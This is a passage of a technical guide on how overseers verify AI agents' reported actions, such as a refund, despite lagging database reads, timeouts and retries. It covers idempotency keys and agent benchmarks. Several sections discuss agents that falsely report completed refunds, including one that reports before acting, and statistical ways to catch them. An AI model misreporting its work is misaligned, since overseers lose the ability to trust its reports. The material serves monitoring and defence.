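The S3 behavior in the first row changed on 1 December 2020. Before then, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Update*, S3 could accept and safely store a file that some fetches and listings didn't yet show. Now, according to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, any fetch or listing that starts after the client receives a successful reply to an upload includes the new file. Advice to distrust S3 listings is therefore out of date, but changes to bucket settings still take time to take effect. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first turning on versioning, which keeps old copies of files, before changing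 any files in the bucket.

One of the two exceptions to DynamoDB's strong reads is the global secondary index, a copy of a table arranged by a different field. AWS's *consistentRead* states that a strong read of such an index returns an error. If a shop stores refunds by refund number and the overseer searches by order number, the search may well use one of these indexes. The error prevents the overseer from mistaking a lagging read for a strong one.

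The other exception is harder to notice. AWS's *How DynamoDB global tables work* covers tables with copies in several regions. In the default mode, a strongly consistent read includes the latest change made in its own region, but it can miss a change made in another region and return old data without an error. A reader in another region may also see only part of a transaction, such as a refund without its accounting entry. A stricter mode prevents stale reads, but the shop must choose it when creating the table, and that mode doesn't support transactions.

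According to Microsoft, a program can also override a Cosmos DB account's strong consistency default for its own reads, which then use a single copy of the data. An overseer should therefore check the setting on the request as well as the one on the account.

A lagging read can also produce a false confirmation. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a lookup straight after creating a virtual server may return "NotFound" although the server exists. After a request to shut the server down, the same error doesn't mean that it has stopped, and it may still be running. If an agent reports that it has deleted a server and the overseer finds nothing, the cause could be a lagging read, just as it could be when a search for a new refund comes back empty. The overseer therefore needs as strong a read to verify a deletion as to verify a creation.

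An accurate read of a permissions record may not show whether a change has taken effect. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* warns that people may still be able to use a role after an administrator has revoked it. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them. If the agent was asked to lock out a former contractor, reading the policy shows only that the rule has changed. The overseer also needs evidence that the service now refuses the contractor's requests, and one refusal isn't conclusive because some servers may still apply the old rule for a while. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* gives a similar warning about Amazon's permissions and adds that caching can delay a change further.

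In Microsoft Graph, searches, counts and some filters on Entra data use a separate index, and Microsoft requires programs to send the header `ConsistencyLevel: eventual` with them. In *Remove requirement for ConsistencyLevel header from MS Graph API calls*, a developer asked Microsoft to drop this requirement. The product manager replied that Microsoft didn't want to hide the fact that only some responses are eventually consistent, because hiding it would break programs that expect to see their own writes.

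### Which read to try first

When a service offers several ways to look up a refund, the overseer should generally prefer them in this order:

1. **Fetch the refund by its identifier from the main record.** This usually has the strongest guarantee and doesn't depend on a filter or an index. In DynamoDB, the overseer also has to request a strong read.
2. **List the refunds with a strongly consistent read.** S3's file listing has this guarantee.
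3. **List them with a read that may lag.** This can confirm that a refund exists, but an empty list is inconclusive. Chargebee's lists belong here.
4. **Use a search index.** The service has to process each record again before a search can find it, which adds another delay and another step that can fail. Stripe's search and Graph's advanced queries belong here.
5. **Open a cached page.** A dashboard may show data from the last time someone loaded it, however current the database behind it is.

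This order is for checking whether the refund exists. Checking the "exactly one" clause in the postcondition still requires a complete, strongly consistent list, which also helps when a timeout leaves the overseer without a refund number. If the service can look up refunds by the shop's own reference, the overseer can use "refund-5031-a7", but should first check whether that lookup reads the main record or an index.

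Even the main copy can lose a change that the service has acknowledged. All Things Distributed describes databases that send changes to a backup only after replying to the client. If the main copy fails before sending them, the backup that replaces it lacks the latest writes. Entra reduces this risk by copying each write to a second datacenter before it reports success. If a service doesn't do this and an acknowledged refund is missing just after an outage, the overseer should ask the provider before blaming the agent.

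Checking for a record too early can also make later checks less reliable, because some caches store a "not found" reply and return it after the record exists. Codementor's *AWS S3 Consistency Model* (2020) describes how this could happen in S3 before the change that December. If a program checked for a file, found nothing and then created the file, the next fetch might still fail to return it.

An overseer who takes a snapshot before the agent acts could have the same problem with any service that caches negative answers. Looking up "refund-5031-a7" in advance, to confirm that it doesn't exist yet, might cache a "not found" reply that the service keeps returning after the refund is created. It is safer to take the snapshot from a strongly consistent list of the order's existing refunds and to look up the new reference only after the agent has acted. If the service offers only cached reads,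 the overseer can request a fresh copy with the HTTP header `Cache-Control: no-cache`, but some caches ignore it, so an empty result still means "unknown".

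## How long to wait before a missing change counts as a failure

When a service offers no read that is guaranteed to include a completed refund, the overseer has to wait and search again. An empty search is weak evidence of a failed refund five seconds after the agent's report, and strong evidence by the next morning. How quickly the evidence strengthens depends on how likely the refund was before anyone searched and how soon completed refunds appear in that search.

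### From an empty read to a probability

Let p be the probability that the refund took effect, given everything the overseer knows apart from the read itself, such as the agent's track record, the harness's log and any receipt. Let F(t) be the chance that a real refund is visible to this read by time t. An empty read at time t can come about in two ways. Either the refund is real but not yet visible, with probability p(1 − F(t)), or there is no refund, with probability 1 − p. The probability that the refund is real, given the empty read, is therefore:

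p(1 − F(t)) / (p(1 − F(t)) + 1 − p)

The same rule is easier to use with odds, because an empty read multiplies the odds that the refund is real by 1 − F(t). If p is 0.95, the odds start at 19 to 1. An empty read from a search that still misses 5% of real refunds lowers them to about even.

The table gives results for three invented cases. In the first two, the lag is exponential with a mean of 10 seconds, so a missing refund is equally likely to appear in the next second no matter how long it has been missing. In the third, the delay is log-uniform between 40 seconds and 2 hours, so it is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 minutes as between 30 and 60 minutes. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) uses this distribution to simulate requests that take effect after the agent has stopped waiting.

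| Time of the empty read | Mean lag 10 seconds, p = 0.95 | Mean lag 10 seconds, p = 0.999 | Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 60 seconds | 0.045 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 5 minutes | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.92 |
| 1 hour | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.72 |

A p of 0.95 is slightly high, given the 7% rate of false reports in Advani's tests. In the second column, the overseer also has a receipt for a completed refund, which raises p to 0.999. The refund is then still more likely real than not after an empty search at one minute, which would be good evidence of failure without the receipt. In the third column, an empty search after five minutes has barely any effect.

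F must cover every delay that is still possible. If the service has confirmed that the refund is complete, only the visibility lag remains. If the call timed out, F is measured from when the harness sent the request and must also cover the in-flight delay, which agents in Li's tests tended to leave out. If a service guarantees that it carries out every request within Δ seconds and shows every change within another λ seconds, an empty read after Δ + λ seconds proves that there is no refund. But Li notes that few services document a limit on in-flight time.

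For some searches, F never rises. Stripe lets a shop search for charges marked as refunded, but the filter returns only charges refunded in full. If the $120 was for one item in a $300 order, that search will stay empty forever, and p will not change.

### Why several empty reads may count as one

Suppose the overseer searches the same lagging copy at 10, 20 and 30 seconds and finds nothing each time. With a mean lag of 10 seconds, a real refund has a 37% chance of still being invisible at the first search, 14% at the second and 5% at the third. A refund missing at 30 seconds was also missing at 10 and 20, so only the 5% counts, and it cuts the probability of a real refund from 0.95 to 0.49. Multiplying the three chances would give about 0.25% and wrongly cut the probability to 0.045. Searching more often finds a real refund sooner, but it doesn't make an empty result at 30 seconds stronger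 evidence that there was no refund.

Reads from different copies add some evidence, but less than multiplying the copies' separate probabilities of delay would suggest, because the same congestion or fault can delay many copies together. In 2026, Leon measured how long deleted keys kept working for the security company Aikido, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each of ten trials, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests per second until Google had accepted none for several minutes. Some servers rejected the key within seconds, while others accepted it for up to 23 minutes. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another.

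If those two trials were equally typical, Google would accept an average of 42% of requests at that point. An overseer who multiplied 42% by itself ten times would put the chance of ten acceptances in a row at about 0.02%. The true chance would be nearly 5%, because ten in a row would happen about 9% of the time in the slow trial, even if every request went to a random server. The overseer would therefore be far too confident that nobody had deleted the key.

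### Estimating the lag

A shop can estimate F from its own past refunds. For each refund it knows to be real, the harness records when the service confirmed it, when each later search missed it and when a search first found it. If a search 20 seconds after confirmation missed the refund and one at 40 seconds found it, the lag was between 20 and 40 seconds. The harness also has to keep refunds that hadn't appeared by the last search, recording each lag as longer than the time searched, because leaving them out would make the service look faster than it is.

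Another method is to make harmless test writes, such as adding a tagged note to a test customer and searching for the tag. *Toward a Principled Framework for Benchmarking Consistency* (2012) describes an experiment in which one computer wrote the current time to a record three times a second and another read it fifty times a second. The difference between the reader's clock and the time in the record showed how stale the data was. According to the paper, results for a dummy record may not predict the lag for other records.

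Leon's results support that warning. Deletion took up to 23 minutes to take effect for an ordinary Google API key, about one minute for a newer kind of Gemini key, and about five seconds for a service account key. The shop should therefore use test writes that resemble refunds as closely as possible.

The test should also measure the effect specified in the postcondition. Google's console hides a deleted key immediately, so timing the key's disappearance from the console would have given a lag of zero.

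Small samples are weak evidence about the slowest cases. In Leon's ten trials, the window ranged from nearly 8 minutes to nearly 23, with a median of about 16. Even if nothing about the service changes, the next deletion has a 1 in 11 chance of taking longer than all ten. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes, which is sensible, but ten trials are too few to estimate how often a deletion will take longer than that.

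If a shop times n refunds and all of them appear within a minute, it can be 95% confident only that the share of slower refunds is below roughly 3/n. For ten refunds, the exact limit is 26%. If the miss rate were that high and p = 0.95, a missing refund would still have an 83% chance of being real. To rely on the table's figure of 0.045 for that chance, the shop would need to time about 1,200 refunds with none late. To get the chance below 0.05 when p = 0.999, it would need nearly 57,000 such refunds, whatever the deadline.

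### When the service itself is behind

A wait time based on normal delays can be too short during an outage. Stripe's *Search customers* warns that new data can then be up to an hour behind. Even an hour may not be enough. According to IsDown's *Outage in Stripe* (2025), searches in Stripe's dashboard left out newly created objects for some users from 10:44 to 13:35 UTC on 15 April 2025.

Rare outages can greatly raise the probability that a missing refund was actually made. Suppose that 1% of refunds fall in an outage during which nothing new appears for an hour, and that the rest have a mean lag of 10 seconds. With p = 0.95, if a search at 60 seconds finds nothing, the probability that the refund was made is still 0.19, compared with 0.045 without outages. After ten minutes it is still 0.16, because an outage is delaying almost every refund that was made but hasn't appeared.

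The overseer can check for lag by making a test write just after the refund. If neither appears in the search, the search is probably behind, and there is no particular reason to suspect the agent. If only the test write appears, lag is less likely, though still possible if the service handles the two separately.

Some services report how current their data is, which is more useful than an average delay. PayPal says a transaction can take up to three hours to appear in *List transactions*, but each response includes the time of the last refresh. An empty list is not evidence that a refund failed if the last refresh came before the refund. A later refresh makes the empty list much stronger evidence, although PayPal doesn't promise that a refresh includes every earlier transaction.

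Stripe makes a clearer promise for its Data Pipeline, which copies a shop's records to the shop's own storage. According to Stripe's *Data Pipeline data freshness*, each export has a "data as of" time and includes all data from Stripe's API up to that time, apart from some derived datasets. Stripe also publishes how long it takes for half of the data to arrive, how long for 90%, and the longest delay it expects. In its example, data typically arrives six hours after the event, so the pipeline suits a nightly audit better than a support desk.

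If the shop runs its own database, the provider may measure the lag. For a DynamoDB table with copies in several regions, AWS publishes how long writes take to travel between each pair of regions. AWS gives 0.5 to 2.5 seconds as typical for regions in the same part of the world. That figure is useful for planning, but an overseer should use the current measurement when a record is missing.

### How long real lags are

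*Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for predicting F. It defines t-visibility as the probability that a read returns a given write, or a newer one, if the read starts t seconds after that write commits. This is F(t) with t measured from when the database confirms the write.

Their model is called WARS, after four delays: the write's journey to a copy of the data (W), the copy's acknowledgement (A), the read request's journey to a copy (R) and the copy's response (S). A simulation repeats these steps many times:

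1. A coordinating server sends the write to all N copies and reports success once enough of them have acknowledged it.
2. After t seconds, a coordinating server sends a read to all N copies and returns the newest value among the first responses it needs.
3. The read is stale if every one of those responses came from a copy that received the read request before it received the write.

The estimate of F(t) is the share of simulated reads that aren't stale. The researchers compared the predictions with measurements of a real database, Cassandra, over 50,000 writes for each set of delays, and the typical error was 0.28%. They then fitted the model to response times from LinkedIn and from Yammer, a provider of private social networks for companies. The results below assume three copies of the data, with each read and write waiting for only one copy to respond.

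| Source of the delays | Chance of seeing the write immediately | Time until the chance is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Spinning disks on several continents | 33% | 113 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |

An average lag is a poor basis for a deadline, as Yammer's result shows. An immediate read was about twice as likely to succeed at Yammer as on LinkedIn's spinning disks, but a small share of Yammer's writes were very slow, so reaching a 99.9% chance of success took 30 times as long.

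Bailis and colleagues simulated these lags from response times and did not observe them directly. Yammer actually waited for two of its three copies on both reads and writes, and the model predicts no stale reads with that setting. The simulations also leave out server failures, which would add more slow cases, and any queue or search index in front of the database.

*Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) reports Facebook's measurements of 12 days of live requests to TAO, the system that stores and caches the site's social data. Tracing one in every million objects captured more than 2.7 billion requests. Only about 0.0004% of reads of items such as posts and user profiles returned a result that a linearizable system would not have allowed.

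The 0.0004% figure understates the chance that a read-back misses a real change. Only 1 in 450 of the measured operations was a write, so most reads came long after the last change, when every copy had caught up. An overseer always reads soon after a write, when stale results are most common.

Later figures from the same company, now called Meta, measure time from the write, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Meta (2022) reported that 99.99999999% of writes to TAO's caches were consistent within five minutes. In *Skybridge*, Lyerly, Pruett and colleagues (2025) used a checker that samples writes and reads each one from every group of caches in every region two seconds later. Normally, 99.993% of the results were up to date. Adding Skybridge, a second channel that tells caches which items have changed, raised the share to 99.99998% for reads that return an error when freshness is uncertain.

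If a payments service were as fast as TAO without Skybridge, where 99.993% of writes are visible within two seconds, one empty read at two seconds would lower p, the probability that the write succeeded, from 0.95 to about 0.001. It would be wrong to extrapolate to longer waits by assuming an exponential lag, because most writes arrive almost at once and a few take far longer. An exponential distribution fitted to the two-second figure would make a lag of even ten seconds practically impossible, yet Lyerly and colleagues write that lag at Meta can range from milliseconds to hours.

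The application can add far more delay than the database. *Archiving the Relaxed Consistency Web* (2013) looked for tweets missing from users' timelines and found that gaps of an hour were not rare, whereas earlier studies had measured database lags in seconds. It attributes most of the difference to the software that assembles the timelines. The figure is old, but a refund that has reached the database could also be slow to appear if it still has to pass through a search index or a reporting tool.

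### Setting a schedule and a deadline

Mansoor and colleagues suggest repeating the query until the data settles as one way to check a postcondition. The overseer then has to decide how often to query and when to stop.

The gaps between searches should grow. If the overseer searches after 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds and keeps doubling, it will find a refund that appears after four minutes by the eight-minute mark. Covering two hours takes 12 searches, compared with 1,440 at five-second intervals. This matters because services limit reads. Stripe allows up to 20 search operations per second, so a shop that searched for every missing refund once a second would reach the limit with 20 refunds missing.

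Retrying too often can also make a lag worse. Lyerly and colleagues describe an outage at Meta in which background tasks couldn't see recently written data because of a long lag. So many of them retried that they clogged the queues and brought the system down. Adding a small random offset to each search time helps keep many agents' searches from arriving at once.

Meta's monitoring service, Polaris, is a good model for a schedule. When notified that a record has changed, it checks the cached copies and requeues any mismatch for another check on the same machine. It reports mismatches that persist past set marks, such as one, five and ten minutes. Bypassing the caches to query the database takes a lot of computing resources, so Polaris does this only when a mismatch has lasted past one of those marks, by which time most of the harmless ones have disappeared. An overseer can likewise start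 with searches that use few resources and save a slow or demanding authoritative read for the deadline.

The deadline should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Let A be the harm from a false alarm, in which the overseer treats a successful refund as failed, and M the harm from missing a failed refund. If q is the probability that the refund succeeded, the expected harm is qA from raising the alarm and (1 − q)M from staying silent. Raising the alarm does less expected harm once q falls below M / (A + M).

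Suppose that missing a failed refund costs the shop $20 in complaints. If the alarm only asks an employee to look up the order, a false alarm might cost $5, and the threshold is 0.8. If the alarm leads the shop to pay the customer again, a false alarm costs at least $120, and the threshold is 0.14. For the three cases in the first table, the deadlines would be:

| Case | Ask an employee | Treat as failed and pay again |
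|---|---|---|
| Mean lag 10 seconds, p = 0.95 | 16 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Mean lag 10 seconds, p = 0.999 | 55 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Delay from 40 seconds to 2 hours, p = 0.95 | 40 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |

A shop therefore needs an early deadline for looking into a missing refund and a later one for anything that moves money. The risk of an outage can make the later deadline much later. With the 1% outage risk described above, q is still 0.16 after ten minutes, so the shop shouldn't pay again until any outage would be over. The rule compares acting now with never acting, so the overseer should still wait if another search is due in a few seconds and the delay would do no harm.

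A published limit can make it easier to choose how long to wait. Kit's *Eventual consistency*, a guide for developers who build on its email marketing service, says that delays of more than five minutes are outside the expected range. It asks developers to report such delays to support with the request identifiers and times. The harness should record both for every call, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

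### False reports during the wait

A simpler policy is a fixed grace period. With PayPal's list, the overseer could ignore every missing refund for three hours and then investigate any still missing. This produces few false alarms, but a refund that the agent invents at nine o'clock goes uninvestigated until noon. If the agent reports 20 refunds an hour and 7% of the reports are false, about four false reports are awaiting investigation at any time.

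A grace period can also permanently hide a false report. An agent that reports a refund at nine but sends the request at eleven will pass a check at noon, although its report was false for two hours. The overseer can catch this by comparing the refund's creation time with the time of the report. The grace period should apply only to the search for the refund. The overseer can check the harness's log for a refund request immediately and delay any step that depends on the refund until the refund appears.

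Tracking how often each agent's effects are overdue helps when the overseer can't tell whether a particular missing effect is slow or was falsely reported. Suppose the overseer counts a refund as overdue if it is missing after 30 seconds, when about 5% of real refunds are still invisible. An honest agent with 200 reports would have about 10 overdue refunds. If 7% of the agent's reports were false, it would have about 23, of which 14 don't exist and 9 are slow. A single overdue refund doesn't prove that a report was false, but an honest agent would have 23 or more by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such batches.

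The overseer should then lower p for that agent, which brings its deadlines forward, and check its past reports more closely. The comparison is fair only between agents that used the same service for the same kind of action during the same hours, because if the service is slow for an afternoon, most of an honest agent's refunds can be overdue.

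## Retrying without acting twice

An overseer who has waited and still sees no refund has to decide whether to send it again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give an exact rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of all histories that fit both what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. A retry is justified if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The service guarantees that this repeat can't create another effect.
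- In every history in W, the original request has ended without an effect.

The word "ended" matters because even a strongly consistent read can't rule out a request still in flight. If that request takes effect after the read, a retry will pay the customer twice.

### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the harness sends the refund request for order 5031, waits 30 seconds for a reply and gives up. If it couldn't connect to the payments service, the service never received the request, so the harness can safely try again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* contrasts this with a connection that breaks partway through, which leaves the caller unsure whether the operation succeeded. The request or the reply may have been lost, or the service may still be working on the request. A refund that the service makes after the harness has stopped waiting is called a late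 commit.

A blind retry is one that the agent sends without checking for the effect or reusing a key. Liu and colleagues take a single decision by an agent and work out its result in each history that fits an empty search. For order 5031, the number of refunds would be:

| Agent's choice | The request ended without effect | The request is still on its way | The refund exists but the search can't show it |
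|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only a retry with the original key produces one refund in every column. A blind retry can also produce one refund by luck, so Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified separately from its outcome.

Agents often retry blindly. In *Did It Happen?*, Sun (2026) tested five models on pairs of situations built from 81 software engineering templates. The agent received the same timeout in both situations, but the operation had taken effect in only one. An agent that always retries will succeed in one situation and create a duplicate in the other, so the pairing keeps a lucky policy from looking like a good one. According to Li's summary of the results, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun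 didn't cover lagging reads or partly completed operations.

### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending an email is not. An idempotency key makes other operations safe to repeat. It is a unique label that the caller sends with a request and any retries so that the service carries out the request at most once.

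Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* give the current rules for v1 of the company's programming interface. A refund on order 5031 would go as follows:

1. The harness generates a random key and saves it with the task before it sends anything.
2. It sends the key with the refund request, in a header called `Idempotency-Key`.
3. Once Stripe has begun to carry out the request, it saves the status code and text of its reply under that key.
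4. If the harness repeats the request with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply and makes no new refund. The header `Idempotent-Replayed: true` marks the reply as a copy.
5. If a repeat has the same key but a different amount, Stripe returns an error.
6. Stripe keeps the key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. After that, a request with the old key counts as new and can produce a second refund.

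If a repeat arrives while Stripe is still processing the original request, Stripe returns a 409 conflict error. The harness should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second refund. Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before it starts executing a request, such as an invalid parameter or an exceeded rate limit, so the harness can retry once it has dealt with the cause.

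An idempotency key can prevent a second refund without showing whether the first one went through. Stripe can return a 500 error after a refund has taken effect, and it saves that error, so every retry with the same key returns the same 500. Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome as indeterminate and not to send a new key until they know whether the refund went through. If they have no result after 24 hours, they should stop retrying with any key and find out what happened another way.

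Stripe's newer v2 interface recognises a key for 30 days, according to its *API v2 overview*. Unlike v1, if the first attempt failed or only partly succeeded, a repeat makes Stripe try to finish the work and return an updated reply. Most of Stripe's functions are still in v1, where keys can expire sooner, so a harness that assumes the 30-day limit could repeat a refund on the second day and pay twice.

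Idempotency keys have no common standard yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes one in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Under the draft, a service should answer a repeated request with the code 409 if the original is still running and 422 if the repeat has different contents. A service that deletes keys must publish its rules for deleting them.

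The draft's rule for responding to a repeat of a completed request is still under discussion. In the version by Jena and Dalal (2025), a service should return the earlier result, whether success or error, as Stripe's v1 does. In the current version, the service should instead give a reply consistent with completing the request as the user intended. That seems to allow the approach of Stripe's v2, which tries again after a failure.

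Jena and colleagues also warn that a caller can't assume a service will honour a key unless the caller already knows that the service supports keys. PayPal notes that not all of its interfaces accept its version of the header. If a service ignores the key, every retry could repeat the action, even though the harness's log shows a key on each attempt.

Services also differ in how they treat a repeated key with changed contents. Stripe returns an error, which reveals the conflict. PAYONE, another payments company, treats all requests with the same key as one request, even if their contents differ, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Suppose an agent requests a $12 refund, notices the mistake and sends a request for $120 with the same key. PAYONE would return its reply to the $12 request, which the agent could easily mistake for confirmation of the $120 refund.

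### How keys fail

A key prevents a duplicate refund only if every attempt, including the first, carries the same key. If the first attempt has no key, or the agent generates a new one for the retry, the service can't match the retry to the first attempt.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout when the prompt also contains a wrong one. Each decision involved one of four software tasks, and the prompt stated the service's rules for reusing keys. When the prompt labelled the wrong key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 decisions, chose the wrong key in 11 and left 19 unresolved. With the label "Alternative key string", it reused the right key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right key every time. The misleading label was meant to provoke the mistake, and the models had to answer without reasoning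 first, so the test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

It is safer not to let the model handle keys. Li suggests that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key that the model supplies on a retry. The harness also has to save the key before the first attempt so that it can reuse the key after a crash. Stripe gives the same advice for retries that continue after a program restarts.

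Some systems compute the key from the request instead of generating it at random. The formula that Mansoor and colleagues use is:

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents of the request, time bucket)

A time bucket is a fixed interval, and the formula gives identical requests within one interval the same key. Suppose each bucket lasts an hour. The agent sends a refund at 11:59:50, the call times out, and the harness recomputes the key for a retry at 12:00:20. The retry falls in a new bucket and gets a new key, so the service can make a second refund.

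The opposite error can happen within a bucket. Suppose a customer returns two identical $20 items, one at 12:10 and one at 12:30. The shop's two refund requests have the same contents and fall in the same bucket, so they get the same key. The service answers the second request by repeating its first reply, and the agent reports a refund that was never made. Longer buckets make duplicates at the boundary rarer but block more legitimate repeats.

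Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper uses a single key for all its own attempts at an action, so crossing a boundary is harmless unless the key is recomputed, which could happen if the program restarts or the model calls the tool again. The key's other inputs can also change between attempts, since a different agent may take over the task or the model may reword the "reason" for the refund.

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) describe a business system that computes the key from selected fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the earlier result. They regard this as protection against agents that retry after a timeout, and it works for that. But if a branch's coffee machine breaks, gets repaired and breaks again the same day, the second repair ticket may match the first in every selected field. The tool would then return the old ticket,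 and nobody would come to repair the machine.

Both problems go away if the key depends on the task and not on the time or wording. For order 5031, the harness can generate a key when it creates the reference "refund-5031-a7" and save the two together. The order number alone would not be enough as a key, because an order can have more than one legitimate refund. The harness should still send the reference with the key so that an overseer can find the refund in the service's records.

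### Checking before each retry

For services that don't accept keys, an agent can look for the effect and retry only if it is missing. Mansoor and colleagues call this verify-before-retry. Their wrapper, which sits between the agent and its tools, combines it with keys:

1. It sends the request with the key k.
2. If the reply clearly indicates success or failure, it returns that result to the agent.
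3. If the reply is ambiguous, as after a timeout, it pauses and checks the postcondition.
4. If the check returns "true", the wrapper reports success. If it returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same k. If it returns "unknown", the wrapper goes on to the next round.
5. When it has used up its rounds, it returns "failure".

The researchers tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated environment, with 25 runs for each combination of task, fault level and method. At the highest fault level, each call had a 35% chance of timing out. On the task of activating a customer and sending one welcome message, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate side effect from 72% to 20% (18 runs to 5). On a task that involved recording an invoice, the share fell from 76% to 20%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the samples are small, but differences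 this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison favors the wrapper, however, because the prompt for the ordinary agent told it to retry failed calls without checking the outside system and to leave out idempotency keys. The 72% therefore describes an agent that was told to retry blindly. The results also can't show how much of the improvement came from the check and how much from the keys.

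A separate test at the medium fault level compared three ways of handling an ambiguous reply. Blind retries succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking and then retrying in about 72%, and checking without ever retrying in about 80%. The duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20%, respectively. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking provides most of the benefit and that agents should retry sparingly.

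Their advice seems sensible, but this test may favour agents that don't retry. Each method's success and duplicate rates add up to 100%, which suggests that duplicates were the only way to fail. If requests never disappear, an agent isn't penalised for never retrying. With a payments service that does lose requests, the same agent would leave some customers unpaid.

The wrapper's main flaw is that its last step reports a still-unknown outcome as a "failure". The tests allowed only one retry, so a single inconclusive check was enough to cause this. An agent that receives "failure" for order 5031 may tell the customer that the refund didn't go through, or call the refund tool again, even though the refund may exist. With a limit of one retry, the printed procedure also returns "failure" immediately after sending the retry, without reading the reply. The wrapper should return "unknown" as a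 separate result, so that the agent doesn't start over as if the refund had failed.

### Why reading back can't always prevent a duplicate

A wrapper without this flaw would still create duplicates if the original request were in flight. Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent this when the write accepts no key and the in-flight delay has no known limit.

Suppose a request times out at t₀. In the "absent" world, the service never carries it out. In the "late" world, the service carries it out at t₀ + δ. In both, reads show a change only after a lag of λ. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed.

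**Proposition 1.** If a policy always completes the task in the absent world within time T of the timeout, then it always creates a duplicate in the late world when δ > T + λ.

The proof has four steps:

1. In the absent world, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, so it does this by t₀ + T.
2. In the late world, the original's effect isn't visible until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every read returns the same result in both worlds.
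3. Because δ > T + λ, the agent reaches t₀ + T before it can see any difference. It therefore sends the request again in the late world too.
4. The original takes effect at t₀ + δ, so there are two effects.

The condition on δ is stricter than necessary, because the two worlds look the same up to t₀ + T whenever δ + λ > T. An agent that always resolves a timeout on order 5031 within ten minutes will therefore pay twice if the original refund takes effect after eleven minutes. To avoid the duplicate, the agent must sometimes leave the task unfinished, for instance by handing it to a person.

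**Proposition 2.** Suppose a service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Then an agent that repeats a request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement produces the effect exactly once.

A retried request takes effect exactly once, whether the original was lost, took effect, is still in flight, stopped partway or arrived twice. All copies carry the same key, so at most one takes effect, and the agent retries until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

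Real services meet these assumptions only in part. Stripe's v1 API can return the same saved 500 error on every retry, so the acknowledgement never comes. It can also delete the idempotency key after a day. Retrying therefore can't guarantee that the refund happens, but it does prevent a double refund for as long as the service keeps the key.

### How often agents duplicate their actions

Li built the LIMBO benchmark to measure how agents behave in these situations. It simulates six services for billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, a database and software deployment. LIMBO injects faults where requests reach a service and keeps a ledger of every effect that actually occurs. It grades agents using the ledger, so it doesn't need a model to judge the results. An extra charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

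The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models, from the old GPT-4.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Li treats six of the nine as frontier models, and their duplicate rates depended heavily on the type of fault:

| What happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The write took effect and the reply got lost | A timeout | 0.5% |
| The write took effect and the service returned a server error | Error 500 | 8% |
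| The write took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had already taken effect, found that it had, and did not repeat it. Two weaker models, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, created duplicates in 18% of these runs and in 47% of those with a misleading server error.

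When a request commits late, checking before retrying leads to duplicates. The agent looks for the effect, finds nothing because the request is still in flight, and sends it again. GPT-6 Astra did this least, with duplicates in 25% of late-commit runs, and Grok 4.7 did it most among the frontier models, at 72%. These rates are imprecise because the tests used only twelve task templates. For Astra, the 95% interval is 13% to 42%.

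All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a read with a documented lag, and they waited for that lag after the error. Suppose the lag is 120 seconds, an agent gets a timeout 30 seconds after sending the request, and the write takes effect at 90 seconds. The agent waits 120 seconds, reads at 150 seconds and finds nothing, because the write won't appear until 210 seconds.

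In redelivery, the network delivers one request twice. The reply indicates success, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate, and only a key on the original request can prevent one. Eight of the nine models had a rate of 74% or 75%. The rates therefore mainly reflect how many of the tested writes accepted a key or were naturally safe to repeat, and depend little on how careful the models were.

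Every task in the main experiment ended with an instruction to do each action exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six models and compared the results on the same tasks. For faults that a read could resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%, mostly among the weaker models. For late commits, they rose from 58% to 71%. Few customers or employees phrase their requests that carefully, so the rates in the table are probably too low for ordinary instructions.

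### Keys on every write

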